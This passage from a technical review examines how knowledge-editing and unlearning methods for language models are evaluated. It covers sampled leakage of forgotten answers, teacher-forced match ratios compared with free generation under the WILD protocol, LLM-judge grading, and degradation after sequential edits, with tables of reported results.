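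The same kind of bound shows why the number of samples matters. If none of ten samples contains the original answer, its probability could still be as high as 26% at a 95% confidence level, compared with about 0.3% if none of 1,024 does. Scholten and colleagues drew 1,024 answers to one question from TOFU, a dataset of facts about invented authors, and found that unlearning methods with identical greedy scores had visibly different distributions of answers. Across the dataset, however, the average sampled score for two of the methods matched the greedy score, so for those methods the single greedy output was a fair guide to the average but did not show the variation around it.

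Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured how leakage grows with the number of samples. Their measure takes the highest score among k answers to each question and averages these scores over all questions. When the score is either leak or no leak, this equals the average over questions of 1 − (1 − r)^k, where r is now the chance that a single answer to a given question leaks. They estimated it from 200 samples per question, using a small Llama 3.2 model trained on TOFU. The table gives the share of questions with at least one leak, at temperature 1 and without a top-p cut-off. NPO and BLUR-NPO are unlearning methods.

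| Model | 1 sample | 8 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 30.7% | 55.2% |
| Retrained without the facts | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |

Leakage rises steeply with the number of samples, but more slowly than the formula would predict if every question had the same r. If every question leaked at NPO's average rate of 20.6%, eight samples would reveal a leak on 84% of questions, compared with the 47.6% observed. Some questions must therefore leak often and others hardly ever. For the same reason, an average residual probability over 1,000 edits can't go straight into the formula.

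Reisizadeh and colleagues also found that top-p mattered more than temperature. With p at 0.2, leakage on TOFU stayed nearly constant as the number of samples grew, even at a high temperature. The definition of top-p would suggest this, since the model can only sample the most likely token whenever that token has more than 20% of the probability.

### How much residual probability is normal

One objection to all these tests is that even unedited models spread probability over wrong answers. The last row of the table above supports this objection. Reisizadeh and colleagues retrained the model in that row without the facts it was supposed to forget, yet over 128 samples it produced a matching answer to 62.2% of the questions. Presumably many of the answers are guessable, and the automatic scorer may accept some that are wrong. In a similar test on news articles, the question was which bus route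 would replace route 666 to Hel in Poland. A model retrained without the article also gave the correct number, 669, at least once in 64 attempts.

NPO looks better when its 74.5% is compared with this baseline. It closed about 69% of the gap between the model before unlearning and the retrained one with one sample, and about 53% with 128 samples. BLUR-NPO leaked less than the retrained model throughout. A score well below the baseline may mean the model has learned to avoid the right answer or has stopped answering properly. On a separate test of hazardous biological knowledge, the NPO model leaked nothing because it produced gibberish.

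Zero isn't always the right target for an edit either. *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (2026) describes SoftEdit, which edits a model towards the spread of answers people give when a question is ambiguous or a matter of opinion. The location of a university's headquarters has a definite answer, but a model may still divide its probability among several wordings and wrong guesses. In EVOKE, for example, the unedited GPT-J assigned the original answers to related questions an average probability of only 12.61%, although Zhang and colleagues had checked that it could recall them.

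Editing itself may spread probability further across answers. In *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025) link editing to underconfidence. In *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a sampling-based test and found that several kinds of weight-changing edits consistently raised uncertainty, which the usual success scores had missed. But greater uncertainty could raise the probability of any wrong answer, so it isn't evidence that the original answer survived.

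A useful baseline must therefore include other wrong answers. In *CaseEdit*, Reddy and Kuo (2025) tracked the probabilities of five options: the original answer, the new answer and three unrelated distractors. After one AlphaEdit edit to a small Llama 3.2 model, most of the probability moved to the new answer, but some often remained on the original, and the distractors shared the rest. If the original answer is no more probable than a comparable distractor, its remaining probability looks like ordinary uncertainty. If it is fifty times as probable, the model probably still retains some of the original fact. That would fit the finding in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) that some later attention heads still carry the original knowledge.

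However, the distractors need to be chosen carefully. A model that had never learned where Gazi University is might still prefer Ankara to Glasgow or Lima because "Gazi" sounds Turkish. Istanbul and Izmir would be fairer comparisons, but Ankara might still be a better guess than either.

The cleanest baseline would use invented facts, as TOFU does. A researcher could train one copy of a model on an author born in Lima and edit the birthplace to Oslo, then train a second copy on Oslo from the start. The extra probability that the edited copy gives to Lima compared with the second copy, averaged over many such authors, would measure how far the edit falls short of learning the new fact from the start. For facts from a model's original training, where retraining would take too much compute, researchers can instead report the original answer's probability before and after the edit, alongside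 the probabilities of several equally plausible wrong answers.

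## Scoring each word with the correct answer supplied

zsRE records don't include an original answer, so the usual zsRE score is based only on the new one. For each token in the new answer, a program gives the model the correct earlier tokens (teacher forcing) and checks whether the model's top choice is correct. The match ratio is the share of tokens the model gets right, so partly correct answers receive some credit.

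### How the score works

Let x be the question and y₁, y₂, …, y_L the L tokens of the new answer. The program takes four steps:

1. It joins the question and the new answer into one text.
2. It runs the edited model once over the whole text. At every position, the model gives a probability to each possible next token, based only on the text before that position.
3. For each position in the answer, the program takes the most probable token.
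4. It compares that token with the one in the new answer.

The model's prediction at position j is therefore

t_j = the token v with the highest P(v | x, y₁, …, y_(j−1))

and the score for one edit is

match ratio = (number of positions where t_j = y_j) / L

Efficacy is the average of this ratio over all edits. In free generation with greedy decoding, the prediction depends on the model's own earlier tokens instead:

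g_j = the token v with the highest P(v | x, g₁, …, g_(j−1))

Yang and colleagues illustrate the difference with the question "Who wrote the song 'If I Were a Boy'?" The new answer is "BC Jean and Toby Gad". The edited model still starts its answer with Beyoncé, who recorded the song and was presumably the model's original answer. For simplicity, the example treats each word as one token.

| Position | Answer text supplied | Model's top choice | Correct token | Match |
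|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | Beyoncé | BC | no |
| 2 | BC | Jean | Jean | yes |
| 3 | BC Jean | is | and | no |
| 4 | BC Jean and | Toby | Toby | yes |
| 5 | BC Jean and Toby | Gad | Gad | yes |

The match ratio is 3/5, or 60%. But when the model answers freely, it writes "Beyoncé is the writer" and stops, and none of those words match the new answer. (Yang and colleagues also add some context to the prompt in the free version, so teacher forcing isn't the only difference between the two.)

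The edit failed at the first token, where the model had to choose between the two answers. The later tokens are much easier to predict. Given "BC Jean and Toby", the model can predict "Gad" using only the information that Toby Gad is a songwriter, and may not need the edit.

Partial credit can raise the score even without teacher forcing. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses an edit that changes Watts Humphrey's institution from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Suppose the edit does nothing and the model still answers "Illinois Institute of Technology". If each word is one token, three of the four tokens match the new answer, giving the failed edit a match ratio of 75%.

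### When every token must match

If an edit counts as successful only when every token matches, teacher forcing gives the same result as greedy free generation cut off at the length of the correct answer, even though teacher forcing shows the model most of that answer. This can be proved by induction.

Suppose first that the model passes under teacher forcing, so t_j = y_j at every position.

- At position 1, both procedures give the model only the question. Their predictions are the same, so g₁ = t₁ = y₁.
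- Suppose the first k − 1 freely generated tokens are all correct. The model's input at position k is then the same in both procedures, so g_k = t_k = y_k.

By induction, the whole free answer is correct. Conversely, if the whole free answer is correct, teacher forcing supplies the same earlier tokens that the model generated, so t_j = g_j = y_j at every position j.

The same argument shows that the first error comes at the same position in both procedures. They can differ only after that error, when teacher forcing replaces the wrong token with the right one while free generation continues from the mistake. For one-token answers, the two procedures are identical.

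Yang and colleagues consider teacher forcing the most serious flaw in the usual tests because it reveals both the content and the length of the correct answer. But the proof shows that revealing the content can't turn a failed answer into a fully correct one, so it inflates the score only through partial credit. Revealing the length is a separate problem because the test ends at the last token of the new answer, whatever the model would have written next.

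#### How much partial credit can hide

Let M be the average match ratio and E the share of edits on which every token matches. If no answer has more than L tokens, every failed edit loses at least 1/L of a point, so

1 − M ≥ (1 − E) / L

and therefore

E ≥ 1 − L × (1 − M)

E also can't be higher than M. With answers of up to five tokens, a match ratio of 90% means that between 50% and 90% of the edits are fully correct. At 50%, the other half of the edits have exactly one wrong token each, and that token could be the first one, which determines whether the model gives the original answer or the new one.

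#### Where the equivalence stops

The proof assumes greedy decoding. Suppose the new answer has five tokens and the model assigns each a 60% probability given the tokens before it. Every token is the top choice, so the edit passes under both teacher forcing and greedy decoding. But sampling produces the whole answer only about 8% of the time (0.6⁵).

It also assumes that the answer ends after L tokens. A model that writes "BC Jean and Toby Gad, and Beyoncé" passes both versions of the test, because neither covers the sixth token. One remedy is to add the model's end-of-answer token to the target as token L + 1, so that the proof covers the complete answer, including where it stops. But the model may end a good answer with a full stop or a new line instead, so a fair test would have to accept several endings.

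Both procedures must also use the same prompt. Adding an instruction such as "Please answer the question" to only one of them changes the model's input from the first token onwards, so the proof no longer applies.

A correct answer worded differently from the reference causes a different problem. If the model answers "Toby Gad and BC Jean", both procedures agree in rejecting it, but a human reader would call it correct. The match ratio under teacher forcing might be 4/5 here, since only the first token has to be wrong, so partial credit is more accurate than exact match in this case.

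### The same edits with and without teacher forcing

In the study that measured log-likelihood margins, Gu and colleagues also scored the same edits in three more familiar ways. The first used teacher forcing. The second let the model generate its own answer and required an exact match. The third used an LLM judge to compare the model's answer with the new answer. The table gives efficacy on zsRE as a percentage.

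| Method | Llama 3, teacher forcing | Llama 3, free | Llama 3, judge | Qwen2.5, teacher forcing | Qwen2.5, free | Qwen2.5, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 45.7 | 18.1 | 34.0 | 41.9 | 13.2 | 22.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2 | 78.0 | 84.4 | 90.6 | 64.0 | 53.7 |
| RLEdit | 93.6 | 72.5 | 58.9 | 86.0 | 42.9 | 41.2 |
| UltraEdit | 89.9 | 58.5 | 56.6 | 74.2 | 23.3 | 31.3 |

All three methods score much lower without teacher forcing. UltraEdit drops by 31 points on Llama 3 and by 51 on Qwen2.5. The differences between methods also grow. On Llama 3, AlphaEdit leads UltraEdit by 6 points with teacher forcing and by almost 20 without it. Rephrased questions show the same pattern, with UltraEdit falling from 83.1% to 49.2% on Llama 3.

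Gu and colleagues call both of the first two scores "exact match", and their formula for efficacy requires the whole answer to be right. By the proof above, two such scores could not differ this much if they used the same prompt, greedy decoding and the same cut-off. With 1,000 facts, the share of fully correct answers must be a multiple of 0.1%. Every Llama 3 score without teacher forcing meets this condition, for example 78.00% and 72.50%, but scores with teacher forcing, such as 96.16% and 89.88%, do not. The teacher-forced score is almost certainly an average match ratio, so the comparison removes both partial credit and teacher forcing.

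Partial credit could account for nearly all of the drop for two of the methods. Most of the new answers are under five tokens long. If none had more than four, the formula above would put the share of fully correct edits on Llama 3 at no less than 74.4% for RLEdit and 59.5% for UltraEdit, close to the 72.5% and 58.5% observed in free generation. For AlphaEdit, the minimum would be 84.6%, well above the observed 78.0%. Some of its answers may have started correctly and then continued with extra text, or the prompts may have differed. The gap could also come from answers longer than four tokens, which have more chances to contain an error.

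#### The score before any edit

With teacher forcing, the unedited Llama 3 already scores 45.7% (first row of the table), so the edit does not account for all of UltraEdit's 89.9%. Some of that starting score reflects real knowledge, since the new answers in this version of zsRE are meant to be true and the judge accepted 34.0% of the unedited model's answers.

But a model can also score almost as well on facts it doesn't know as on facts it does. Liu and colleagues gave an unedited Llama 3 model 2,000 zsRE questions that normally test specificity, and had another language model check whether its answers agreed with the dataset. On the 67% of questions where they disagreed, Llama 3 still predicted 37.6% of the answer tokens correctly under teacher forcing, although it never produced the whole answer. On the questions where they agreed, the figure was 40.6%, only three points higher.

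Liu and colleagues attribute this partly to common word sequences that are unrelated to the question, as when "Institute of Technology" follows "Massachusetts". The low score on known facts is probably due instead to how instruction-tuned models start their replies. They often open with a phrase such as "The answer is", so the first token is scored as wrong even when the model can answer correctly.

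Subtracting the unedited model's score removes some of the inflation. On Llama 3, AlphaEdit's gain over the unedited model rises from 50.4 points with teacher forcing to 59.9 without it, while UltraEdit's gain falls only from 44.1 to 40.4. On Qwen2.5, however, UltraEdit's gain falls from 32.3 points to 10.1, so teacher forcing made a mostly unsuccessful set of edits look fairly successful.

#### Where the judge disagrees

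An LLM judge can accept a correct answer that is worded differently, which probably explains why AlphaEdit on Llama 3 scored higher with the judge than with exact match. RLEdit's lower score with the judge (58.9%) than with exact match (72.5%) is harder to explain. At least 13 of every 100 edits must have passed exact match but failed with the judge.

One likely reason is that the judge read more of the output. Its instructions say to mark an answer wrong if the model repeats it, and Gu and colleagues note that the usual setup lets a model write up to 512 tokens, even though most of the new answers are very short. A model that gives the right name and then repeats it for a paragraph could pass an exact-match test that cuts the output off at the length of the correct answer, but fail with the judge. Gu and colleagues see this as a weakness of the judge, because the difference in length may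 bias the grading. But the repetition is a defect for anyone who has to read the output.

None of these three scores measures what happened to the original answer. The match ratio treats a wrong first token the same way whether it is the original answer, as in the Beyoncé example, or something unrelated.

### How it became the usual score

The early definitions were stricter than the score that became common. In 2021, Mitchell and colleagues counted an edit as successful only if the entire new answer was the model's most probable answer. A program can't compare every possible answer, so checking the top choice at each position is a reasonable shortcut. But averaging the results over positions makes the test less strict, because it gives partial credit.

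Yang and colleagues traced teacher forcing through the code that researchers share. They found it in three places:

- The code released with ROME adds the tokens of the new answer to the prompts on which it tests the model.
- The code for IKE, a method that edits through examples in the prompt, puts the new answer after the examples and the question.
- EasyEdit, a software library that implements many editing methods, appended the new answers to the prompts in the version that Yang and colleagues used in February 2025.

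ZJUNLP's *Evaluate*, from the EasyEdit documentation, also describes the averaging. The function for reliability and generalization finds the most probable token at each position, compares it with the correct one and returns the mean accuracy. A copy of the library's code that ZJUPeng posted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, does this with one run of the model and one average. The same file also contains a function that lets the model freely generate up to 20 tokens.

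According to Yang and colleagues, later papers, including those on WISE and EMMET, inadvertently inherited teacher forcing by building on this code. EasyEdit has since added Yang and colleagues' stricter test alongside the old one.

Researchers also had practical reasons to use teacher-forced scoring. Language models are trained by predicting each next token of an existing text, so the code that computes the training loss already produces everything the score needs. The test is also fast because one run of the model covers the whole answer, while free generation needs a new step for every token. Gu and colleagues report 0.05 minutes for the teacher-forced test and 1.82 minutes for free generation. They estimate that the LLM judge would take almost 11 hours if it graded the answers one at a time. The gap of about two minutes between the first two methods hardly matters for a final result,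 but it adds up for a researcher who tests hundreds of settings.

Teacher forcing also makes partial credit more sensible. Suppose the edited model answers "The songwriters BC Jean and Toby Gad". Under free generation, this correct answer is cut off after five words, leaving "The songwriters BC Jean and", and scores 0/5 because no word matches the new answer at the same position. Under teacher forcing, the model could miss only the first token and score 4/5. For a long answer, such as a full sentence, the match ratio can show that an edit has taught the model most of the content, whereas under exact match one different word would make the whole answer count as a failure.

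Newer papers have dropped teacher forcing to different degrees. *HoReN* (2026) lets the model generate its own tokens, but fixes the output to the length of the new answer and still scores the fraction of tokens that match. The Beyoncé answer would score zero under this rule, but "Illinois Institute of Technology" would still get 75%. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) treats free generation as a core measure, arguing that it is closer to how people use a model. It suggests that large weight changes widen the gap between teacher-forced and free-generation results.

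## Letting the edited model answer freely

Yang and colleagues tested how much the usual score depends on supplying part of the answer. They scored the same edits once with the usual method and once with the edited model writing its own answer until it stopped. They call the second protocol WILD ("Without Intervention, Live Decoding"). They also built a dataset, QAEdit, from existing question-answering benchmarks.

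### The questions and the edits

QAEdit has 19,249 questions. Of these, 3,610 come from Natural Questions (real Google searches), 11,313 from TriviaQA (which draws on trivia websites), and 4,326 from SimpleQA (short factual questions from OpenAI). Each question is an edit prompt, and its correct answer is the new answer. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4 to reword each question and to identify its subject, which methods such as ROME need. In one record, the question is "To whom was Grete Stern married?" and the new answer is "Horacio Coppola". The record has no field for the answer the model gave before the edit.

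Yang and colleagues edited each model only on questions it had answered incorrectly before editing. That left 12,715 questions for Llama 2 (the 7-billion-parameter chat version), 10,213 for Mistral 7B and 10,467 for Llama 3 (8 billion parameters). QAEdit edits therefore correct mistakes rather than replacing true answers with false ones, as CounterFact edits do. The filter also gives unedited models much lower scores on QAEdit than on zsRE.

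They tested FT-M, MEND, a corrected version of ROME, MEMIT, GRACE and WISE. They left out MEND on Llama 3 because the two are incompatible. In the main experiment, every edit started from the unedited model, so no edit could interfere with another.

The two protocols differ in four respects:

| | Old protocol | WILD |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The question alone | "Please answer the question:", then the question in a Q-and-A layout |
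| Generation | Teacher forcing | Free generation with greedy decoding |
| Stopping point | The length of the new answer | A full stop, a new line or the model's own end marker |
| Metric | Match ratio | LLM judge |

The judge is GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. It receives the question, the new answer and the edited model's reply, and marks the reply correct or incorrect. Under its instructions, a reply can be worded differently from the new answer but is incorrect if it contradicts that answer or repeats it over and over.

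### From 96.8% to 38.5%

On Llama 2, the six methods averaged 96.8% under the old protocol and 38.5% under WILD. The paper's abstract describes the higher figure as previously reported performance, but it equals the average that Yang and colleagues measured on QAEdit under the old protocol. Both figures therefore come from the same model, questions and methods, so the comparison is stronger than the abstract suggests.

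The table shows success on the edited QAEdit questions, in percent, with the old protocol first and WILD second.

| Method | Llama 2 | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0 / 61.1 | 100.0 / 56.2 | 100.0 / 56.0 |
| MEND | 94.2 / 33.3 | 90.3 / 54.4 | not tested |
| ROME | 95.5 / 58.5 | 84.5 / 55.5 | 98.7 / 69.1 |
| MEMIT | 92.9 / 55.2 | 85.0 / 56.3 | 96.7 / 64.9 |
| GRACE | 98.3 / 1.2 | 99.1 / 1.8 | 99.9 / 1.8 |
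| WISE | 99.8 / 21.6 | 97.9 / 2.4 | 91.0 / 12.1 |

GRACE and WISE lower the average considerably. Without them, the WILD average on Llama 2 is 52.0%, compared with 95.7% under the old protocol. The four methods that change existing weights still lose more than 40 points, but the 38.5% average understates the success rate of a typical weight-changing edit. On Llama 2, WISE ranked second and GRACE third under the old protocol, but they rank in the last two places under WILD.

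To test whether QAEdit was harder than the older datasets, Yang and colleagues also ran both protocols on 10,000 records each from zsRE and CounterFact. Averaged over all models and methods, switching from the old protocol to WILD lowered success from 95.6% to 43.8% on zsRE, from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact, and from 95.6% to 38.9% on QAEdit. These drops were all at least 40 points, while success under WILD differed by at most 17 points between datasets. Under the old protocol, QAEdit was no harder than zsRE.

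### Which change matters most

Yang and colleagues then changed one part of the test at a time, using 3,000 randomly chosen QAEdit questions and Llama 3. These are the results for ROME, in percent:

| Test | Question alone | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing, cut at target length, match ratio | 98.5 | 93.0 |
| Free generation, cut at target length, match ratio | 96.7 | 85.1 |
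| Free generation, cut at target length, judge | 95.4 | 78.3 |
| Free generation, model stops by itself, judge | 47.8 | 55.6 |

When the prompt contains only the question, removing teacher forcing lowers ROME's score by 1.8 points, and replacing the match ratio with the judge lowers it by another 1.3. Letting the model continue until it stops lowers the score by 47.6 points, which is 94% of the total drop.

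The instruction spreads the loss more evenly across the steps. Adding it to the old test lowers the score by 5.5 points, removing teacher forcing lowers it by 7.9, bringing in the judge lowers it by 6.8, and letting the model stop by itself lowers it by 22.7. The last step still accounts for just over half of the total loss.

All five methods' scores drop sharply at the last step when the prompt contains only the question. The next table compares the judge's verdicts on replies cut at the target length with its verdicts on the full replies.

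| Method | Question alone, cut | Question alone, full | Instruction, cut | Instruction, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0 | 20.2 | 75.1 | 52.8 |
| ROME | 95.4 | 47.8 | 78.3 | 55.6 |
| MEMIT | 88.6 | 46.1 | 70.4 | 52.9 |
| GRACE | 99.2 | 30.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| WISE | 70.0 | 4.6 | 48.2 | 10.8 |

The instruction makes the prompt differ from the one used for the edit, so the model gives the new answer less often. But it also seems to encourage a short reply, so the model adds less after the answer. For FT-M, the second effect is much larger, and the instruction raises its score on full replies from 20.2% to 52.8%.

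*CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar dependence on the prompt in WILD scores for 3,000 zsRE edits on Llama 3. One fine-tuning method scored 69.5% with the instruction and 25.2% without it, while a version of the paper's own method scored about the same either way (71.1% and 72.8%). Readers therefore need to know the prompt to interpret a WILD score.

#### The case against teacher forcing

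Yang and colleagues mainly blame teacher forcing, but their measurements support this only if teacher forcing includes fixing the answer's length. When the prompt was the question alone, supplying the answer's content raised the score by 0.2 points for GRACE, 1.8 for ROME, 3.6 for MEMIT and 14.3 for WISE. It added nothing for FT-M, which got every token right with teacher forcing and so, by the proof in the previous section, had to get every token right without the supplied content. Fixing the length raised every method's score by 42 to 80 points.

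Supplying the content matters more with the instruction than without it. It adds 7.9 points to ROME's score, 13.7 to FT-M's and 24.6 to WISE's, though the stopping point still has a larger effect on all three. GRACE is the exception, as its score falls from 41.2% to 3.6% when teacher forcing ends. Nearly all of the 41.2% must have been partial credit, since the judge accepted only 0.3% of GRACE's answers.

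If a researcher removes teacher forcing but still cuts the output at the target length, as in *HoReN*, most of the score inflation may remain.

A match ratio needs two texts of equal length, so Yang and colleagues could use only the judge when they let the model decide where to stop. The judge also penalizes repetition. Replies in the last step are therefore both longer and held to a stricter standard for content, which limits how precisely the experiment can separate the effects of the two changes.

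The other limitation is that WILD scores are lower in this experiment than in the main results on Llama 3, and the gap is unexplained. ROME scores 55.6% rather than 69.1%, and MEMIT scores 52.9% rather than 64.9%. Scores on a random sample of 3,000 questions should be within about two points of those on the full set, and under the old protocol the two sets agree to within 0.2 points. Something about the free-generation test must have differed between the two runs, so the relative size of the steps is probably more trustworthy than the exact scores.

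### Why edited models keep writing

Yang and colleagues give examples of three kinds of extra text, but not how common each kind is.

- Repetition: asked who got the first Nobel Prize in physics, the edited model writes "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" again and again.
- Irrelevant information: asked for the first woman nominated to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of India's parliament, the model begins with the new answer, "Mary Kom", but continues that she is the first woman boxer to qualify for the Olympics.
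- Incorrect information: asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, the model writes "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd".

A likely cause is that the training target for an edit usually stops at the last word of the answer, with no end marker, so the edit doesn't teach the model what should follow "Röntgen". ROME may add to the problem because it changes what the model retrieves when processing the subject. The subject is still in the text after the model has answered, so the edit probably continues to favour the same name.

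In a follow-up with the same lead author, *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) added an end marker to the new answers for every method they tested. Their own method, LocFT-BF, fine-tunes a small part of the model, making several passes over all the edits in small batches. Under WILD, it scored about 99% on each of three datasets after 3,000 edits to Llama 3. It also scored 96.3% on 1,000 QAEdit questions with a different model, Qwen1.5-MoE. High scores are therefore possible under WILD, even though it is strict.

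The end marker alone doesn't explain this success. With the same marker and the same 3,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3, AlphaEdit scored 64.5%, UltraEdit 34.9% and MEMIT 26.2%. The closest comparison between the two papers is FT-M on Mistral after 1,000 sequential zsRE edits, which scored 46.5% in the original WILD experiments and 41.1% in the follow-up with the marker. The marker brought no visible gain there, though other settings may have changed too.

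Implementation matters as well. LocFT-BF, the fine-tuning method that scored 69.5% in the tests by Ikram and colleagues, scored 99.0% in its own paper under nominally the same protocol, with the same model, dataset and number of edits. Ikram and colleagues took their baselines from the EasyEdit library, so the two teams may have trained the method differently.

### What the failures reveal about the original answer

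A WILD score of 55.6% means that 44.4% of edits failed, but the original answer didn't necessarily survive in all of those. With the instruction, the judge accepted 78.3% of ROME's replies when it read only the first few tokens, so at most 21.7% could have opened with the original answer. The true figure is probably lower, because some of the rejected replies may have opened with another wrong answer or with a phrase such as "The answer is". At least 22.7% of edits produced an acceptable answer at first and failed because of what came next.

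With the question alone, the limit for ROME is 4.6%, although 52.2% of its full replies failed. For FT-M, the limit rounds to 0.0%, although almost 80% of its replies failed. Almost none of the failures behind FT-M's score of 20.2% were therefore cases of the model still giving the old answer.

The choice of questions makes the score even less suitable for measuring whether the original answer survives. The models had answered all of these questions incorrectly, so their original answers may have been little more than guesses. A model with no information about Grete Stern's marriage might name a different photographer when the question is reworded, in which case there is no stable original answer for the edit to overwrite.

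CounterFact had the highest WILD score, even though its edits contradict true facts that the models often know. If surviving knowledge were the main reason for failure, CounterFact should have had the lowest score. The datasets also differ in the length and form of their answers, so this comparison is only suggestive.

GRACE is the only method whose failures are probably mostly the model's original answers. The instruction apparently moves the model's internal state outside the radius of the stored entry, so the original weights produce the answer. GRACE's success at the target length falls from 99.2% to 0.3%, as expected if the unedited model were answering questions it had already got wrong.

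The results on reworded questions support this explanation. Under WILD, GRACE scored 8.7% on reworded questions and 1.2% on the edited ones with Llama 2. Yang and colleagues had selected questions that the model failed in their original wording, but an unedited model would get a few of the rewordings right. They attribute the low scores of both GRACE and WISE mainly to errors after a correct answer. Their figures support this for WISE, which falls from 48.2% to 10.8% at the last step, but not for GRACE, whose score is already almost zero before that step.

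The original answer can also return later in a reply that began with the new one. *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* (2024) tested this in dialogues that brought up knowledge related to the edited fact. For instance, after an edit that made Richard Dawkins the author of *Misery*, the conversation turned to Dawkins's profession as a biologist. In 38% of the samples, the model first gave the new answer, then denied it and went back to the original. In another 22%, it denied the new answer without settling on either.

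*Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* includes an example of the same behaviour within a single reply, where the model states the edited fact, retracts it and answers from its original knowledge. Text after the edited answer can therefore contain evidence about the original one, but the WILD judge gives such a reply the same verdict as one that repeats "Röntgen" ten times. To use free answers to test whether the old fact survived, researchers would have to record the model's answer before the edit and have the judge report whether it appears anywhere in the reply. Even then, as Gu and colleagues point out, a judge reads only the output, so it can't establish whether the old knowledge is still in the model.

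### Whether extra text should count against an edit

The Rajya Sabha example is a good argument for reading the whole reply. When the reply is cut to the target length, only "Mary Kom" remains, and it counts as correct. The full sentence is about boxing and never answers the question. Here the old test counts a statement the model didn't make, and WILD correctly rejects it.

The Röntgen example is less clear. Anyone reading that reply would learn the correct name, and a developer could remove the repetition with a simple filter. Marking the reply as a failure would be wrong in a test of whether the edit installed a new answer, but the reply is plainly defective if the test is meant to decide whether to release the edited model to users.

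The two kinds of failure can have separate scores. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) treats repetition as a matter of fluency and measures it by counting repeated short sequences of words. One of its edited models wrote "Dutch language" over and over, for a count of 183. Reporting this kind of count beside the success rate would let readers decide how much the repetition matters.

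WILD stops generation at the first full stop or new line, which makes it lenient in one respect. If the model would follow "Mary Kom." with a paragraph of nonsense, the judge receives only the name. The rule could also cut off a correct answer that contains a full stop, such as "J. R. Hind", after the first initial.

Yang and colleagues don't count the three kinds of extra text, so their results don't show how many of ROME's failures are harmless repetition and how many are false statements. The most useful compromise is probably to publish scores for both the cut reply and the full one, as they do in this experiment. A high score for the cut reply and a low score for the full one suggest that the model produces the new answer but doesn't stop properly. If both scores are low, the model usually didn't produce the new answer at all.

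### How far to trust the judge

The judge seems reliable on short, exact answers. When FT-M reproduced every token of the new answers, the judge marked 100.0% of them correct. For the other methods, the judge's scores on the truncated replies were slightly lower than the match ratios, as expected if partly correct answers get no credit.

Longer replies are harder to grade, and most of the result depends on them. The judge's instructions illustrate the rules with a single question, about the names of Barack Obama's children. "Malia" alone is incorrect because it is incomplete, "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" because it includes an extra name, and both names given four times because of the repetition. The instructions don't cover a true but irrelevant addition, or a name that appears only twice. Yang and colleagues justify using a judge by its popularity and its general agreement with human judgement.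 Having human graders check these particular replies would be stronger support, because badly edited models produce text unlike most of what such judges grade.

Ikram and colleagues kept the judge's instructions but capped replies at 40 tokens. The cap should reduce the bias from long replies that Gu and colleagues warn about, while still leaving enough text to show the first signs of repetition.

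The judge has a clear advantage over exact match when the target answer contains an error. In one edit that Ikram and colleagues print, the question is what voice type the singer Marina Rebeka has, and the target is the misspelling "mezzo-srano". The model edited with AlphaEdit answered "mezzo-soprano". Exact match would reject this and accept the misspelling, while a judge would probably accept both. Ordinary fine-tuning produced a repeating "mezzo-srano-srano-srano", which should not count as a clean success under any sensible rule.

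A finer scale can separate some of these cases. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* has its judge write a short rationale and then give scores from 0 to 5, choosing the lower score when in doubt. It also compares these scores with human ratings. A reply that completes one step of the reasoning and then goes off topic gets a 3, while the reply that retracts the edited fact gets a 0. WILD can also use other metrics, including exact match, in place of the judge.

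### A thousand edits in succession

Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 QAEdit edits to the same model, one after another. Average success under WILD fell to 9.3%, or 2.8% without FT-M, which averaged 40.5%. (Their text gives 9.3% as the average without FT-M, but their table shows that it includes FT-M.) ROME, MEMIT and MEND scored 0.2% or less on every model. They also passed at most 2.8% of the tests on unrelated questions. A model that had gone back to its original answers would have passed those tests, so the low scores point more to a damaged model than to surviving facts. *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) describes the same kind of damage in a MEMIT-edited model, which repeated words and could no longer write coherent sentences. Ikram and colleagues measured a WILD score of 0.1% on Llama 3 after 3,000 zsRE edits with MEMIT. The model's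 score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, fell from 69.5% to 22.9%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. GRACE again behaved differently. It passed every test on unrelated questions but gave the new answer only about 2% of the time, as would happen if nearly all its answers still came from the old weights.

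## Testing an edit only on the sentence used to make it

Efficacy tests an edit on the same prompt that the editing method used to make it. The method has already optimized the model for that prompt, so efficacy is close to a score on training examples.

MEMIT shows how close the two are. Let p be the edit prompt, such as "Tim Cook, who works for". MEMIT puts N short pieces of text, x₁ to x_N, in front of it and searches for the internal vector v that minimizes

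−(1/N) × Σ log P(new answer | x_j + p, with v in place) + penalty

As in ROME, the penalty protects the model's other associations with the subject. The method then changes the weights so that the subject retrieves v. The efficacy test gives the model p and checks for the same new answer that the first term rewards.

Low efficacy shows that the edit failed under the easiest conditions, but high efficacy shows little more than that the optimization worked. Rewordings are a harder test, but people also ask about facts mid-conversation, where earlier text can affect the answer. The text MEMIT adds hardly prepares the model for this, since it starts from common words such as "The" or "Because" and has little to do with the fact.

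An edit can even depend on text that users won't supply. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) examines edits made from whole passages. The edited models had trouble recalling facts from late in a passage when asked the question alone, but the probability of the right answer almost recovered when the researchers restored the preceding text.

### Superficial editing

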